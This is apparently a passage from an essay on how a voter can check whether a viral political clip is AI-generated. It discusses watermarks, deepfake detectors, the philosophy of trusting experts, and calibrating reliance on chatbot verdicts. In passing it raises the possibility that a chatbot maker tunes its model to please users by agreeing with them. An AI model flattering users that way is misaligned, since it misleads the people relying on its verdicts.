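|---|---|---|
| Files it accepts | Images, audio, and video under 90 seconds | Images, audio and PDFs, but not video |
| Whose AI watermarks it recognises | Google's only | OpenAI's only |
| If it finds a watermark | Google's AI made or edited all or part of the file | An OpenAI tool probably processed the file |
| If it finds none | Another company's AI may still have made it | Any AI, including OpenAI's, may still have made it |

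A positive watermark check is strong evidence that AI was involved, but OpenAI says that a mark alone doesn't show whether its tools generated the content or only edited it, or to what extent. If someone used an AI tool to brighten a genuine clip of a mayor, the edited clip could carry a watermark even though the events it shows were real. Gemini helps somewhat by reporting which parts of a video contain the watermark.

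A missing AI mark doesn't prove that a recording is real, because many generators add none, some files are older than the marking systems, and marks can be lost when files are shared. OpenAI's guide *Content provenance* tells developers to treat a negative result as an absence of detected evidence, not as proof that a person made the file.

Google's help page is inconsistent about what it means when a check finds no watermark. In one place it says that Google's AI didn't create or edit the file, but further down it says that a watermark may go undetected after many alterations. The second statement is safer to rely on, because a user who read only the first could wrongly rule out Google's generators.

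Gemini's replies can also mix a watermark check with a guess. According to Google, Gemini scans a video's picture and sound for SynthID and then uses "its own reasoning" to write the answer. The scan may be reliable even when the reasoning isn't. In a reply that reports no watermark and natural-looking shadows, the comment about shadows comes only from the kind of inspection that did poorly in the tests above.

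Although both companies use SynthID, each company's tool detects only its own watermarks, so the voter would have to use both tools to look for both marks. She also couldn't upload the video itself to OpenAI's tool. The fact-checking site Lead Stories had this problem in October 2026 with a clip of a policeman freeing a bear cub from a highway barrier. *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) describes uploading a still image from the clip to Verify, which found a SynthID mark. That result applied only to the still, so someone could have made a picture with OpenAI's tools and animated it with another company's generator. Either way, the scene was very unlikely to be a recording.

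Marks can also help show that a recording is genuine. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google's Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to photographs as the camera takes them, and that in May 2026 Google was about to add this for video on recent Pixel phones. If the waiter had filmed the mayor on such a phone and kept the original, the credentials could show that the file came from a camera and record any later edits. They couldn't show whether someone had staged the scene. Since most cameras don't sign their files, a lack of credentials doesn't make a clip suspicious.

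Telling real recordings from fake ones with watermarks and Content Credentials depends on people using the tools and platforms keeping the marks. By May 2026, Google had put SynthID watermarks in more than 100 billion images and videos, and people had checked for them 50 million times. Yet *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) concludes that the public does not widely understand or use such tools, although they help fact-checkers. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that companies have adopted Content Credentials unevenly, and that they work best where platforms preserve them.

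### Calling a dedicated detector

When a file has no mark, a chatbot with the right tools could send it to a dedicated detector. These programs look for statistical traces that generators leave in pixels or motion, which people and chatbots may miss. Lead Stories also ran nine seconds of the bear video through Hive's commercial detector, which put the chance that it was AI-generated at 92.7%, consistent with the watermark.

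Detectors that do very well on familiar kinds of fakes can do badly on others. The study of crisis videos tested seven detectors from published research and measured their AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing would score 50%. The seven had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% on earlier public tests, but on the crisis videos they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on the video generator.

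The detectors' ranking also changed between tests, so a good score on one test didn't identify the best detector for the next. One detector ranked second of six on a public test but last of the same six on the crisis videos. When the researchers set the detectors to flag only 5% of genuine clips by mistake, the detectors caught an average of 4.4% of the fakes from commercial generators, less than the 5% they would have caught by flagging 5% of clips at random.

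That comparison didn't include commercial services such as Hive, which may do better. But a voter who sees "92.7%" can't tell whether the detector was trained on output from the generator that made her clip. If it wasn't, the decimal place doesn't mean the score is precise. A chatbot that repeats the number without that warning would make a doubtful result look more scientific.

The condition of the file matters just as much. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* also tested two AI models trained by their developers specifically to detect generated video. Across five ways of using them, the models caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes in clean files. After the researchers simulated the effects of sharing on social media, the models caught 1.4%. The voter's copy of the mayor's clip has probably been degraded in a similar way, but a reporter who finds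 the person who filmed it can ask for the original.

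## When it is rational to depend on an AI's word

The voter can't do most of this checking herself. She doesn't have the original file, she can't judge a detector's score, and she knows nobody who was in the restaurant. Whatever she believes about the clip, she will mostly be taking someone's or something's word for it. Philosophers have asked for decades when that is reasonable. They were mainly thinking of doctors and scientists, but many of their conclusions apply to chatbots too.

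### Believing what someone else has reasons for

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists some of his beliefs, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He has no evidence for either. He could find the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but nobody has time to do that for all of them.

Suppose a cancer researcher has good reasons to believe that smoking causes cancer, and Hardwig has good reasons to believe that she has them. He argues that he then has good reasons to believe that smoking causes cancer too, even if he could never follow her studies. His reasons are unusual because they are evidence only that the researcher has done the work needed to find out, not evidence about cancer itself.

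Hardwig concludes that rational people sometimes refuse to think for themselves, because someone who insisted on judging everything personally would end up with crude and badly informed beliefs. Scientists also depend on one another. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors and notes that many contributors to such papers don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

The argument that it is rational to defer to experts may not apply to a chatbot. An appeal to experts can pass through several people, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a chatbot tells a voter that a named journalist examined the original file of a recording, the voter is relying on the journalist's work, which the chatbot has only passed on. If the chatbot has instead read fifty posts repeating a mayor's denial that the recording is real, the voter is relying on the mayor's word.

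If the chatbot has only looked at the clip, the voter is relying on its judgment alone. Hardwig holds that sustained and systematic inquiry makes someone an expert, and a quick inspection by a system that often misses good fakes is a poor substitute. The voter may therefore learn more by asking the chatbot who has checked the clip than by asking whether the clip is real.

Hardwig also accepts that a layperson can have good grounds for refusing to defer. The expert may have a stake in the answer, be lying, or be covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves.

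### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig makes the layperson's trust sound blinder than it needs to be. He asks how a novice could choose sensibly between two experts who disagree. The voter would face this problem if the chatbot called the mayor's clip a probable fake and a forensic examiner told the newspaper it was probably genuine. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still learn whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

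Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for deciding which expert to trust: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records. When one of the experts is a chatbot, the two most reliable kinds are its track record and any argument the voter can check for herself.

An argument can rest on facts that a novice can check, which Goldman calls exoteric, or on facts that only experts can assess, which he calls esoteric. If the chatbot argues that the clip is fake because the restaurant was closed that night, the voter can phone the restaurant to confirm that and see for herself what follows, so it doesn't matter how reliable the chatbot is in general. If it argues that the edges of the shadows show traces of a video generator, she can only judge how well it argues.

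Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how experts debate. An expert who answers every objection, while the rival answers none, probably knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. They are weaker still when they come from a chatbot, because a person who knows little about video usually hesitates when pressed for details, but a chatbot can give quick, orderly replies whether it is right or wrong. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people struggled to tell good AI advisors from bad ones by their arguments alone.

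Agreement between sources is weak evidence if they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. A second opinion adds support only if its source would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Two chatbots with similar training can easily fail this test, and the models that judged photographs of dented cars and spoiled food tended to make the same mistakes.

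Goldman allows that the second source can also add support without starting from scratch, if it hears the expert's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none. A reporter who tried to refute the chatbot's verdict and failed would give the voter more reason to believe it than agreement from three more chatbots would.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since experts award them to people who have shown they know the subject. A chatbot's closest equivalent to a credential is a rating from outside testers such as NewsGuard or Full Fact. These ratings are useful to the voter, but at present they mostly give her reasons for caution.

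A novice can often discover an advisor's interests more easily than its competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no money at stake, but its maker does, and some makers also sell video generators. These interests could bias a verdict on the mayor's clip either way. A company might want its chatbot to look vigilant about fakes, or to please users by agreeing with them. The voter can guard against the latter by not revealing which answer she hopes for.

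Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice who can't answer a question today may find it easy later. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must have a special way of knowing, even if nobody else understands it. Similarly, the voter could list the clips she asks the chatbot about and check its answers once the facts come out.

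A voter would have trouble checking an AI's track record on clips, because the facts about most clips never come out. Goldman points out that an expert who picks the right medicine out of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. But with only two possible answers, real or fake, someone tossing a coin would get at least seven out of ten clips right about 17% of the time. The voter would therefore need a long list of checked answers, and by the time she had one, the company might have replaced the model.

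### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

If the voter finds an advisor with an excellent record, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues for preemption, in which an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons instead of being added to them. Preemption is justified if the person judges, after careful reflection, that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. Zagzebski developed the view partly to defend religious authority, but accepts that an inanimate object such as a GPS can also be authoritative.

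The main argument for preemption comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the advisor judges 80 of 100 clips correctly and the voter judges 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 44 clips, and the advisor will be right on about 32 of those and the voter on about 12. If she always follows the advisor, she gets 80 right. If she sticks to her own view on 11 of the 44, chosen roughly at random, she gains about three correct answers, loses about eight, and ends up with 75.

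Zagzebski supports this with an experiment on rats and people. If a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one 25%, rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to try to guess when red will flash, so they predict green only 75% of the time and are right about 62.5% of the time.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a person can do better still by following the authority except when it is clearly wrong. If the voter overrules the advisor on only five of the 100 clips, because she was in the room when those five events happened, she gets 85 right. To do that, she has to keep considering her own reasons. Lackey adds that even someone who always follows an authority doesn't need to replace her own reasons with its word, because she could give its word so much weight that it always outweighs them.

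Much of the dispute concerns absurd advice. Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. Zagzebski says the patient can trust the doctor's authority less than her own belief that this is too many, and the doctor then stops being an authority for her. Lackey objects that if the patient has set aside everything she knows about pills, it is unclear how the advice could strike her as absurd. If it does, she must have weighed the doctor's word against her own knowledge.

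Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) argues that a person's reason to adopt an authority's belief doesn't depend on what the belief is, so if the authority had said the opposite, she would have had a reason to believe that instead. If the authority says both, she has a reason to believe each of two contradictory claims. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* (2021) defends preemption by arguing that a layperson can judge an authority by signs from outside the subject, such as a contradiction or the disagreement of other authorities. Chatbots sometimes provide such signs. Grok gave contradictory answers about the same airport video within a minute, and a user who noticed would have good reason to stop treating it as an authority on that video.

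Lackey proposes that people should treat experts as advisors, the way jurors are supposed to treat expert witnesses. For an advisor the voter already has good reason to trust, the two views give this advice:

| The voter's position | If she replaces her reasons | If she weighs them |
|---|---|---|
| She has no evidence of her own | Believe the advisor | Believe the advisor, since its answer is nearly all her evidence |
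| The advisor says "fake", and so does her own separate evidence | Be as sure as the advisor's answer alone would make her | Be surer than that |
| The advisor says "fake", but a friend saw the mayor take the envelope | Believe the advisor, unless the friend's report makes her doubt its authority | Believe the advisor less, depending on how reliable the friend is |
| Two trusted advisors disagree | Decide which one to treat as the authority | Compare their records and reasons |

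The second row is the hardest for preemption, and Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, criticises Zagzebski's view using cases where a person and an authority already agree. Suppose the voter starts out thinking the clip is equally likely to be real or fake, and her own evidence and the advisor's answer are each four times as likely if it is fake. Either one alone should make her 80% sure that it is fake, and both together 94% sure. If she replaces her own reasons with the advisor's answer, she stays at 80%.

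Lackey's view therefore seems better when people have real evidence of their own, though Zagzebski's is a useful warning to those who only think they do. The voter may feel that the mayor's hand moves strangely, but viewers judge recent fakes so poorly that she would lose little by ignoring this impression.

The dispute hardly matters when someone asks one of today's chatbots about a clip like the mayor's. Even Zagzebski asks people to set aside their own reasons only when they have good grounds to think a source will do better than they would. Today's chatbots miss most of the best fakes, so the voter doesn't have such grounds.

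### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Some philosophers think an AI system could, at least in principle, be an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) draws on Rico Hauswald, who defines authority by what a source does for people. By this definition, a system that is much better placed than its user to provide reliable knowledge can be an authority, even if it has no beliefs. Lange thinks any definition that requires beliefs must be wrong, because it is so natural to regard some AI systems as authorities. This argument is a little hasty, since people can mistakenly treat something as an authority.

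Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that high accuracy isn't enough for expertise, which also takes understanding and intellectual abilities that they think AI systems lack. The Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, an announcement of their article, says AI systems, including large language models, can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. But a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a hybrid with it that is a real expert.

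In the case of the mayor's clip, a forensic examiner may know which generators a detector can recognise and how compression affects it. Together, the examiner and the detector can establish something that neither could alone. The voter can upload the clip to the same detector and get the same score, but without the examiner's knowledge, she and the detector don't form an expert together.

Philosophers usually think of testimony as something a speaker means to communicate, and present chatbots probably have no such intentions. If so, a chatbot's answer may be less like testimony than like a thermometer reading. People trust a thermometer because someone has tested it in conditions like the ones where they use it, so they don't need to judge its sincerity.

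Chatbots don't fit this description neatly either. Unlike a good thermometer, they can give opposite answers in the same minute, and they offer reasons. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, conclude that AI may be a new kind of case that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. They are replying to the philosopher Boisseau, who rejects the comparison between AI and human experts. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

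Whether the chatbot is an instrument or more like a speaker, the voter needs test results showing how well it performs on clips like hers, and a convincing conversation can't replace them. If it is more like a speaker, she also needs to know whether it, or the company behind it, has any reason to mislead her.

Lange turns these concerns into a rule. A user should normally defer to an AI system that has shown itself to be an authority, but should withhold or reconsider if any of four things is true:

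- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system may well not have considered.

The mayor's clip probably fails the first two. Chatbots are bad at recognizing output from the best new generators, and Grok has repeatedly called genuine footage of a politician fake. If the forensic examiner disagreed with the chatbot, or the voter's friend had been in the restaurant, the clip would fail the other two as well.

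Lange presents this rule as a version of the view that people should weigh an authority's word with their other evidence. But when none of the four conditions holds, the user simply defers, which is close to what Zagzebski recommends. The rule's main advantage is that users know in advance what should make them stop deferring.

Users may still struggle to notice when to stop relying on an AI. Lange argues that AI systems lack the signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation and self-doubt, and the models' answers in the photograph study almost never expressed uncertainty. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify for deference. Some AI tools for reading medical scans come close, because they do one narrow job, have been through clinical trials, and let a doctor question odd results. A general chatbot judging a viral clip usually has none of these safeguards.

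### Who answers for a wrong verdict

If the reporter wrongly calls the mayor's clip genuine, the mayor can complain to the reporter's editor or sue the newspaper. The reporter's name is on the article, so later readers can hold the mistake against her. She therefore has a reason to be careful, and the voter has a reason to trust her even if he knows nothing about how she works.

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a similar idea about scientists. Researchers often can't check their collaborators' work, so philosophers of science widely hold that they need to trust one another, not just rely on one another. They can only trust agents who can answer for what they do. AI systems aren't such agents, yet scientists now depend on them, and Koskinen thinks the usual theories can't explain how that can be acceptable.

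The company behind a chatbot can be held responsible for its mistakes, but has little reason to worry about any one of them, because probably nobody else will see a wrong answer that the chatbot gives the voter in a private conversation. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand over part of their thinking to AI enhancements, such as neural implants, remain responsible for mistakes in the result, sometimes together with the designers. If the same is true of ordinary users, the voter remains responsible for telling her neighbours that AI has proved the mayor innocent, even if the chatbot misled her.

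Accountability matters less when there is good evidence of reliability. People can rely on a thermometer that has passed its tests without holding anyone to account for its readings. But the voter has no good record of the chatbot's accuracy on clips like this one, and nobody stands to lose much by misleading her.

### The argument from lack of alternatives

The collapse of trust in recordings does not by itself make it rational to depend on an AI's word. People who used to find out what happened by watching a video still have to believe something, and AI advisors are available to everyone, but these facts don't force people to depend on them.

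As it stands, this argument doesn't work. A hiker whose compass breaks has more need of a stranger's directions, but the stranger is no more likely to know the way. Similarly, learning that fakes have improved gives the voter no reason to think her chatbot is more reliable. She may even have reason to think it less reliable, since better fakes are also harder for a chatbot to detect.

When people can't trust recordings, it can also be harder for them to find out how reliable an AI advisor is. Goldman's novice judges experts by facts that she can later check, and recordings have supplied many of those facts. Suppose a chatbot tells the voter that a bridge across town is still standing. A neighbour's video of the bridge in the river would once have proved the chatbot wrong. If she now asks the same chatbot whether the video is genuine, she is relying on it to check its own claim. Lackey cites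 the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that experts are easiest to identify when people have an independent check that isn't itself in dispute. Rini thought recordings helped keep human witnesses honest, and they can help expose chatbots' mistakes in the same way.

The loss is only partial. The voter can still walk to the bridge, and she can find out about other events from court records, bank statements and people who were there. But these checks take longer than watching a video, and they may be impractical for events far away.

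The best reply on behalf of AI is that people have to rely on something. Hardwig argues that a layperson who can't tell which expert is best, and so ends up with a lesser one, will still do better than if she had relied on her own opinion. Zagzebski says much the same about moral and religious wisdom, arguing that people can make mistakes about whom to trust but have no better option than trusting the wisest among them. On this reasoning, if the best source the voter has left is a chatbot, she should use it.

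That is a good argument for consulting a chatbot, but not for believing it firmly. The voter should choose the best source available, but how much she believes it should depend on its accuracy. Using the earlier figures for towns with cheap fakes, she should think it 69% likely that her mayor's clip is fake before she asks anyone. If the best source is right 55% of the time about fakes and genuine clips alike, its verdict of "fake" should raise that only to 73%. A source that was right 90% of the time would raise it to 95%.

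Hardwig's point about lesser experts also depends on the lesser expert knowing more than the layperson. This isn't always true of a chatbot inspecting a video. In the photograph study, ordinary people caught far more of the hardest fakes than the models did, although they were worse at recognising the real photographs.

A chatbot also usually isn't the only source left. The voter has a local newspaper, and a chatbot that could search the web would probably look there too. The reply is much stronger for someone without such a source. A person who sees a clip of a riot in a country whose language he can't read may not know any reporters there or which outlets are honest. A chatbot that finds and translates a careful local investigation could easily be his best source, and his belief would then rest on the investigators' work.

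Making AI the usual remedy for fakes has risks. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns that relying on AI to resist misinformation can make people overconfident in fallible authorities, even if experts guide the AI. It argues that AI should support public debate among people who check one another's claims. If readers stopped visiting the newspapers that do this checking, chatbots would have fewer good investigations to find.

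The argument also leaves out that the voter can believe neither that the clip is real nor that it is fake. Hardwig recommends suspending belief when experts disagree and a layperson can't tell which of them is best. Zagzebski adds that an authority can also suspend belief, by saying that the evidence is inconclusive, and that people should then do the same. The voter has to decide how to vote by election day, but she can do that while still unsure about the clip, giving it a little weight alongside everything else she knows about the mayor.

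## What calibrated trust requires

A voter who ignored every AI verdict would avoid the bad ones but also lose the good ones. Engineers met this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew didn't intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See call inappropriate reliance on automation "misuse" and rejecting what it can do "disuse".

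Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's abilities. They add that trust should have good resolution, meaning that large differences in ability should produce large differences in trust. A voter's trust has poor resolution if they trust a chatbot that catches 90% of fakes only slightly more than one that catches 10%. Trust should also be specific. A voter may be right to trust a chatbot to translate the caption on a clip but not to judge whether the clip is real, and the right amount of trust may change after the company replaces the model.

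Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, but the voter's attitude matters only if it affects what she believes or does. For her, calibrated trust means relying on the chatbot more where it is more reliable. Researchers who study AI advice call the ideal "appropriate reliance", which means following the advisor when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nobody can do this perfectly, since anyone who always knew when the advisor was wrong wouldn't need its advice.

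### Why the right average isn't enough

Suppose a chatbot judges 70 of 100 clips correctly. A voter knows this, so she follows its verdict on 70 clips and overrides it on 30. She relies on the chatbot as often as it is right, but how many clips she judges correctly depends on which verdicts she follows.

| How she chooses | Correct verdicts followed (of 70) | Wrong verdicts followed (of 30) | Clips she judges correctly |
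|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70 at random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Follows 70 with some skill | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Follows all 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

Every clip is either real or fake, so overriding a wrong verdict gives the right answer. The voter who chooses at random does worse than someone who copies every verdict, although her average is perfect. A survey question about how much she trusts the chatbot couldn't distinguish her from the skilled voter, who gets 22 more clips right. The overall results of the experiment by Yazan and colleagues similarly hid the effects of trust in chatbots. Trust raised accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong, and these effects cancelled out, leaving no clear effect over all the questions.

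*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this subject. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were, which doesn't show whether they could tell good advice from bad. Weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the advice they receive, has the same limit. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes such descriptions of behaviour from measures of whether people were right to change their answers.

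About half of the 22 experiments used a better pair of measures, for which participants have to answer once before they see the advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after good advice / all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite bad advice / all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the voter judges 60 of 100 clips correctly on her own, the chatbot judges 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 28 clips where only the chatbot is right, she switches to its answer 21 times (75%). On the 18 clips where only she is right, she keeps her answer just 6 times (33%). Her score rises from 60 to 69, but she has given up 12 correct answers and would have scored 70 by copying the chatbot every time.

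*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on used-car prices. The 240 participants received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate assessments of the car's photographs and specifications, or an explanation, or both. People who saw only the verdict made the right decision 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who saw everything.

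But the people who saw everything weren't better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% among those who saw only the verdict, and they overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. The evidence that they caught fewer mistakes is weaker than the evidence that they agreed more. Still, the pattern is almost exactly what we would expect if the extra information simply made people agree more often. More agreement improves results when the AI is usually right, but would make them worse if the AI were usually wrong.

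### What "real" and "fake" are worth

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strong a clip is as evidence, can also measure how strong a chatbot's verdict is. For the verdict "real", it is

P("real" given a genuine clip) / P("real" given a fake)

Suppose an advisor calls 95% of genuine clips real, but also 92% of fakes. It is then only 1.03 times as likely (0.95/0.92) to call a genuine clip real as a fake one. A voter who started out thinking a clip equally likely to be genuine or fake should now think it 51% likely to be genuine if the advisor calls it real. If the advisor called only 5% of fakes real, the ratio would be 19, and her estimate should rise to 95%.

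The 92% is close to the result of NewsGuard's test, in which ChatGPT failed to recognise 37 of 40 fake videos without a logo. The 95% is an assumption, because NewsGuard tested no genuine videos. The table shows the effect of changing it.

| Genuine clips called real | Fakes called real | Chance the clip is genuine after "real" | Chance the clip is fake after "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 51% | 62% |
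| 99% | 92% | 52% | 89% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 95% |

An advisor that misses most fakes can still be informative when it calls a clip fake. In the first row, it flags 8% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips, so a "fake" verdict has a ratio of 1.6. In the second row, it still flags 8% of fakes but only 1% of genuine clips, so the ratio rises to 8. A "real" verdict carries almost no information in either row, because the advisor gives it to nearly every clip.

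How much a verdict of "fake" can be trusted therefore depends on how often the advisor wrongly flags genuine clips, which small tests measure badly. An advisor that wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips would still have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 40. The rate may also be higher for some kinds of footage. Grok's repeated errors about Netanyahu suggest that it is higher for compressed video of politicians. If an advisor flagged 8% of the genuine clips of this kind and 8% of the fake ones, its verdict would give no information about whether a clip was fake.

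A single accuracy figure can hide all this. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 clips in the voter's feed are genuine. The advisor in the first row would judge 863 of the 1,000 correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise 86% accuracy. Yet a verdict of "real" from that advisor would raise the chance that a clip is genuine only from 90% to 90.3%.

When fakes are cheap to make, the mayor's clip is only 31% likely to be genuine before the advisor answers. An answer of "real" from this advisor should barely change the voter's belief. An answer of "fake" should raise the chance that the clip is fake only modestly, from 69% to 78%, even though it probably sounds conclusive.

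### When advisors share their mistakes

Two weak verdicts can add up to strong evidence, but only if the advisors don't tend to be wrong together. Suppose two advisors each label 80% of genuine clips and 20% of fakes as real. A "real" verdict from one advisor is then 4 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both label 64% of genuine clips as real (0.8 × 0.8) but only 4% of fakes (0.2 × 0.2), so two "real" verdicts are 16 times as likely for a genuine clip. If the clip had a 50% chance of being genuine beforehand, the two verdicts raise that to 94%.

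If one advisor instead repeats the other's answer half the time and judges for itself otherwise, the probability that both call a genuine clip real is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 72%. The probability that both call a fake real is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%. The joint ratio falls to 6, so the voter should be only 86% confident that the clip is real. If the first advisor always repeated the second, the ratio would be 4, the same as if she had asked only one.

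Chatbots may have learned from much of the same text, and they search the same web, though they don't usually copy one another directly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those questions were about future events rather than clips, but the models in the photograph study also shared many of their mistakes.

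Choosing better chatbots may not solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when they are individually accurate, or when they share a developer or underlying design. Checking one top-scoring chatbot against another could therefore catch fewer errors than their scores suggest.

Different links don't prove that chatbots' answers are independent either. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, found that chatbots from four companies relied on noticeably different sources for the same news but still made similar mistakes on questions drawn from the BBC's Hindi service. For example, the BBC had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%, and chatbots that found those sources repeated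 it.

People easily mistake this kind of agreement for evidence. In the used-car experiment, the same model assessed both the photographs and the specifications. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. But when participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed 80.0% of the correct advice instead of 70.8%, and caught only 25.0% of the mistakes instead of 37.5%. Seeing the assessments disagree barely changed what participants did.

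A useful check must have different sources of error from the chatbot. The voter could phone the restaurant, look for a signed record from the camera, or wait for the reporter who is tracing the original file. Even if the reporter had the same 80% and 20% rates as the chatbot, her agreement would raise the voter's confidence to 94%. Agreement from a second chatbot that copies the first one half the time would raise it only to 86%. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure adds even less.

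### Accuracy on this kind of question

To use any of these ratios, the voter needs to know how well the chatbot performs on clips like hers. The figures that companies and researchers publish often measure other tasks. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. Four scored above 90%, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7%. In the test with photographs of damaged goods, the same model caught 7% of the fakes from the hardest generator. Someone who came to trust it by asking about the news would be badly wrong to trust it on pictures too.

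Even within news, accuracy varied by regional service and question format. It averaged 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% for the other five regional services. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell from 87% on multiple-choice questions to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, which is closer to real use.

Scores dropped most on questions that contained a false detail. Models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The voter could cause such an error without noticing. For example, she might ask why the mayor resigned over the clip when he hasn't resigned, and get a fluent explanation anyway.

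More than 70% of errors in the study arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or the wrong source. When it found the right source, it usually gave the right answer. High scores on news therefore mostly show that chatbots can find and read published reporting. They are weak evidence that a chatbot can judge a clip that no reporter has finished checking.

Accuracy figures that help the voter would give separate results for genuine and fake clips, for originals and compressed copies, and for new clips and those journalists have already investigated. They would also name the chatbot version tested. A company could publish such figures without changing its model.

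### Confidence that matches accuracy

Even with records for a type of clip, the voter can't tell which individual verdicts to doubt. A chatbot could help by stating how sure it is, as long as it is right about 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure.

It isn't enough for a chatbot's confidence to match its accuracy. A chatbot that judges 70 of 100 clips correctly could report 70% confidence every time, and users couldn't tell which verdicts were more reliable. Suppose another chatbot with the same overall accuracy reports 90% confidence on 50 clips and gets 45 right, then reports 50% confidence on the other 50 and gets 25 right. Its confidence also matches its accuracy, but users can tell which half of its verdicts are no better than a coin toss.

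Experiments with real confidence displays have been disappointing. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words. The group that saw no measure was right 65.7% of the time, and the others were right between 61.7% and 64.8% of the time, with no significant differences.

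Some displays made people less careful. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step of the argument reduced how often people opened the links from 56% to 32%, and how often they searched the web from 34% to 25%. They may have felt that the diagram of steps made their own checking unnecessary. The scores came from the model itself, so the experiment tests displays that companies could easily add today. Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so better scores might give better results.

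Calibrating trust is difficult partly because people disagree about what confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she didn't need to.

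Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 Americans a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different confidence labels, source icons or neither. The type of display had only small effects on trust. People could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. The effects of the displays largely disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions of one screenshot, and people who use a chatbot for months might learn how reliable its labels are.

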